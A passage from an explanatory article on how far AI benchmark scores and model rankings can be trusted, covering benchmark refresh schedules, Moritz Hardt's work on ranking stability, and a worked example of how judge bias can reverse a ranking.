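| Public, but nobody checks for nine months | 12 | 10 | 17% | $43,000 once |
| All items replaced every month | 1 | 1 | 0% | $518,000 a year |
| All items replaced every six months | 6 | 1 | 83% | $86,000 a year |
| A sixth replaced every month | 6 | 0.2 | 97% | $86,000 a year |
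| Hidden, checked by its holders | 18 | 1 | 94% | $43,000 once |
| Harder, checked by specialists | 18 | 3 | 83% | $86,000 once |

Starting the check promptly matters more than any of the remedies. Compared with the ordinary public design, hiding the test adds six months of checked life but raises the share by only two points. Replacing a sixth of the items each month works well because the team checks only 400 items at a time.

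Checking the items before release would reduce V to zero in every row, but the items would be a month older when testing began. Spending more also can't shorten every check, because some faults, like those in SWE-bench Verified, appear only once models are much stronger.

### Are the rankings right when the scores are wrong?

A benchmark that no one has checked may still rank models correctly. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them broken but fixable.

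He gives the reasons in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models' accuracy often changes between datasets, even similar ones, but their ranking mostly stays the same. His best example is ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers made as different as possible from ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark of the 2010s. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

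But Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are less reliable, because some models have had more practice for a given test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) compared 61 models and found that their rankings differed between benchmarks. When they gave every model the same extra training for each test, the rankings largely agreed. Outsiders can train open models this way, but often not the leading commercial ones.

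Combining several tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because the order can change with the choice of tasks. On StepBench's four tasks with fixed answers, Gemini 3 Flash averages 71.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 69.7%. With the two written tasks included, GPT-5.6-sol leads by 75.1% to 74.7%. Neither order is wrong, because the two averages measure different things.

The judge is the greatest concern for how-to benchmarks. If it made mistakes at the same rate for every model, the scores would be wrong but the order would be right. Suppose instead that 80% of model A's answers and 77% of model B's are valid. The judge wrongly passes 20% of the bad answers from each, but it passes 90% of A's valid answers and 95% of B's:

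A's score = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76.0%

B's score = 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.20 = 77.8%

B scores higher, although A is better. A five-point difference in how the judge treats valid answers is enough to reverse a three-point lead, and the StepEval judge's accuracy seems to vary between models.

Hardt's argument still holds up fairly well when models' scores are far apart. Four judges from three companies put the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the same order on How2Bench, and the rankings on StepBench mostly stayed the same after the change to new articles. No plausible judge error would put Llama 3.1 8B ahead of GPT-5.6-sol, which scores 38 points higher on whole procedures. GPT-5's 3.7-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus on How2Bench is much less certain.

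A correct ranking is enough for choosing a chatbot, but someone about to follow the chatbot's instructions for treating head lice also needs to know how often such instructions fail, which a ranking doesn't show.
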